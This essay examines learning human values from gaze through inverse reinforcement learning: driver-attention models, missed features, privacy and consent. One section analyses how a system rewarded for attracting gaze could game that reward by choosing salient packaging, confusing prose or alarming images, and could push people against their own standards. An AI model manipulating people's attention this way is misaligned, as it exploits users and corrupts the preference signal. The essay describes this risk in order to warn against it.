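Gaze may be more useful for learning what a person has noticed than what they value. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) needs this information because behaviour depends on beliefs as well as wishes. Wehner's *Data for IRL*, an analysis of what observers would need to record to learn human values, gives the example of someone who takes the long way to a destination because she doesn't know about a shortcut. An algorithm that assumes she knows about it may infer that she enjoys something along the longer route.

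Suppose 20% of walkers prefer the long route for its own sake, and the rest would take the shortcut if they knew about it. Only half of all walkers know about the shortcut. A walker takes the long route.

| What the observer assumes | Probability that she prefers the long route |
|---|---|
| She knew about the shortcut | 100% |
| She may or may not have known | 33% |
| She didn't know | 20% |

Standard IRL makes the first assumption. If the only way to learn about the shortcut is to read a small sign, an eye tracker could show whether she looked at it. If she never did, her choice of route is no evidence of her tastes, and the observer should go back to the 20% he started with.

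Inferring that someone has not read small print because they never looked at it takes a weaker assumption than inferring from gaze what they like. People can't read small print without pointing the fovea at it, whatever they want or fear. Looking at a sign is less certain evidence that someone read it, since they may have been thinking about something else. Someone who never looked directly at a larger object may also have noticed it in peripheral vision.

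*Data for IRL* also covers features that are missing from the data. If a person fetches a key from one corner and then opens a chest in another, an algorithm that has no record of the key may assign reward to the first corner itself. A glance at the lock beforehand could reveal the connection. In a comment on the post, a reader called mistaken beliefs a central obstacle for IRL and doubted that the method would succeed in aligning AI. Wehner agreed that mistaken beliefs were among the hardest problems.

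### Drivers who ignore ice

Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) show the benefit of designing an algorithm to allow for inattention in *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*. Their method infers what a driver attends to from the driver's actions, not from eye tracking, and they tested it on simulated drivers.

In their model, a driver plans with a simplified picture of the road that includes only some of the objects. If $C$ is the set of objects the driver attends to, the value of that picture is

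$$\text{VOR}(s, C) = V(s, \pi_C) - |C|.$$

The first term is the reward the driver can really expect from planning as if only those objects existed. The second is a cost of 1 for each object. Drivers also have habits, such as ignoring ice because they learned to drive somewhere warm. A weight $\lambda_i$ represents each habit, and $\phi_i$ counts the objects of that kind in the picture:

$$P(C \mid s) \propto \exp\left(\text{VOR}(s, C) + \sum_i \lambda_i \phi_i(s, C)\right)$$

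Suppose noticing a patch of ice on an open road raises a driver's expected reward by 5. After the cost of 1, the net benefit is 4, and a driver with no bias notices the patch 98% of the time. A bias of −10 lowers this to −6, and the driver almost never notices the patch. If the ice is beside a parked car, noticing it might be worth 40, and the driver with a bias of −10 will notice it. A driver with a bias of −100 would ignore both patches. Similarly, in Banerjee and colleagues' simulations, a driver with a bias of −10 drove over the first of two patches but not the second, and one with a bias of −100 drove over both.

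To work backwards, the algorithm looks for the biases that make the observed actions most probable, adding up over every set of objects the driver might have had in mind:

$$\lambda^* = \arg\max_\lambda \sum_C P(C \mid s_1) \prod_t \pi_C(a_t \mid s_t)$$

Banerjee and colleagues tested this method on 1,000 simulated drivers with random biases. It recovered the biases for ice and traffic cones well, but was less accurate for parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that drivers attend to parked cars whatever their biases, so their actions contain little evidence of them.

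They then ran standard IRL on 100 trips by a driver who tended to ignore ice. They supplied the driver's true reward but let the algorithm add a bonus for driving on ice, increase the rate of random errors, or change how much the driver cared about the future. Even the best fit was poor. The driver crossed two icy patches about equally often, while the imitation mostly crossed only the first, drove more erratically and sometimes failed to reach the goal. No reward available to the algorithm explained the behavior of a driver who hadn't taken the ice into account.

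This was one scenario, chosen to show that IRL can fail. In a more realistic simulator, the new method recovered three other biases from about 12 minutes of driving. But the researchers assumed that the reward was known and that a driver's mental picture of the road stayed the same throughout each trip. They leave inferring the reward and attention together to future work.

Eye tracking could help with that step. An observer with a gaze recording $G$ could use it to estimate which objects the driver had noticed, and then ask how well each possible reward explains the actions:

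$$P(\text{actions} \mid r, G) = \sum_C P(C \mid G) \prod_t \pi_{C,r}(a_t \mid s_t)$$

If the driver never looked towards the ice, the sets that include it would have little weight, and driving over it would no longer count as evidence that the driver likes it.

Some evidence from real people supports modelling their planning more carefully. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026) added limited foresight to Fu and colleagues' adversarial IRL. The model predicted 64.7% of the actions of people crossing a simulated road, compared with 54.9% for the standard method, and 71.8% of the actions of those overtaking on a simulated highway, compared with 62.9%. It learned a reward consistent with the standard method's, so the gain seems to come mainly from a better account of how people plan.

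Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies here. An observer who discounts the driver's choice is making the normative assumption that people don't choose what they haven't noticed. Most people would accept this assumption, but it has exceptions. Someone may avoid looking at the calories on a chocolate bar because she already suspects the number, and people with a snake phobia avoid pictures of snakes because they know what is in them.

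### Rewarding a system for being looked at

So far, the system has only observed gaze. Once it is rewarded for attracting gaze, it can change what people look at, and showing them things they value is only one way to do that.

In Towal and colleagues' model, value has twice as much weight as salience in attracting gaze. Suppose a company can spend the same money on a better recipe, which raises a snack's value to a shopper by one point, or on a brighter wrapper, which raises its salience by three points. The recipe raises the snack's weighted score for attracting her gaze by $\frac{2}{3} \times 1 \approx 0.67$ and the wrapper raises it by $\frac{1}{3} \times 3 = 1$, so a system that maximised gaze would choose the wrapper.

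People spend more time per word on answers that others have rejected, so rewarding a system for writing text that people read slowly could favour confusing prose. A reward for first glances could favour alarming pictures.

Chang and colleagues hope for a "data flywheel", in which better answers attract more users, whose mouse movements and other signals then improve the answers. They see mouse and gaze data as a way to make up for scarce ratings, which only 1% to 3% of chatbot users give. But in their recordings, the layout affected how people read. People concentrated on the opening words of the answer on the right and on the top-middle of the answer on the left. A system trained on raw gaze could therefore learn about the page layout instead of the answers.

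Chang and colleagues' own training did not produce longer answers. The average length fell from 228.6 to 203.5 with gaze features but no mouse features, and to 202.5 with mouse features but no gaze features. However, they trained each model only once, on recordings of answers that other models had written. A flywheel would repeat the process on its own output, so any trick that held people's attention could grow over many rounds. Chang and colleagues also warn that a flywheel might reduce the diversity of language models.

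Checking the system against people's choices might not reveal the problem, because attracting a shopper's gaze can also change what she buys. Armstrong and Mindermann suggest that a system manipulates or overrides a person's preferences when it pushes her into situations where she acts badly by her own standards. The bright wrapper fits this description, but a system could detect the manipulation only if it had a measure of her standards that didn't come from her gaze or purchases.

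### Are unspoken signals more honest?

The best argument for learning from gaze is that people's statements are unreliable. People forget to mention what matters to them, as the traveller with the long layover did, and they may say what sounds good. Few people control their eye movements closely enough to give a false impression. Jeon and colleagues write that people "leak" information about what they want, and Chang and colleagues use the same word in their title.

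But an involuntary signal need not reflect a person's values. The snake experts' attention was as genuine as anyone's, and an observer who trusted it over their ratings would have concluded that they secretly disliked snakes. The study also measured automatic evaluations, another unspoken signal, and the experts' evaluations distinguished dangerous animals from similar-looking harmless ones, while their attention went to snakes and spiders in general. An observer relying on unspoken signals would first have to decide which one to trust.

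Gaze is also most likely to mislead when people are in conflict with themselves. *Data for IRL* describes an addict who takes a drug out of a strong momentary desire, against the values the addict holds on reflection. Similarly, a former smoker may look at every cigarette in a film. A system that inferred her preferences from those looks would treat a craving she is trying to overcome as something she values.

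Asking people to reflect isn't a perfect solution either, because their considered answers depend partly on how they are asked. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that the order of questions changes how people describe their values, and that people sometimes change their minds about what is rational after hearing an argument.

Still, a person can explain a considered answer, hear objections and correct it later, which she can't do with a fixation she doesn't remember making. This is a good reason to let her answer settle what she values and to use gaze to decide what to ask. If the shopper picks up the chocolate without having looked at the price, a shopping assistant could tell her the price. If she keeps looking at the nuts, it could ask whether she wants to know more about them.

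Gaze may also become a less reliable sign of what people value once they know that something depends on where they look. An employee whose glasses report what she looks at may start looking at whatever her employer would approve of.

### Consent and privacy

Consent is difficult because people produce gaze data without being asked, and they can't withhold it while using a screen as they could withhold an answer to a question. They also can't easily know what they are agreeing to reveal, since the poster experiments showed that people can be poor judges of their own gaze.

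Gaze can also help to identify people, as the Dartmouth study of panoramic scenes found. Caroline Robertson, its senior researcher, told NEPM that technology companies should treat gaze as sensitive behavioural data, especially as they build eye tracking into headsets, glasses and cars. Removing names may not be enough to make gaze data anonymous. Picking one person out of a million would take at least 220 fixations, or a little over a minute of looking, at the rate of 0.09 bits per fixation measured with 15 viewers. This is a best case for the observer, who would also need an earlier recording of the same person for comparison.

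Chang and colleagues asked their participants for consent, recorded no video, and removed worker identities before releasing the data. But they warn that their results might encourage companies to track people's mouse or eye movements without permission. Mouse movement, their most useful signal, can be tracked without a camera, so users would be even less likely to notice.

Inferences about values can also be both intrusive and wrong. A system might record that someone is attracted to alcohol because she keeps looking at the bottles, when she is trying to stay away from them. If this mistake were on a form, she could correct it, but she may never learn what the system has inferred.

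How much of a gaze recording a system has to keep depends on what the recording is for. A car that checks whether the driver saw ice on the road can store that result for a few seconds and delete the rest. If the system is designed to learn her tastes, there is a reason to keep a record of everything she looks at.
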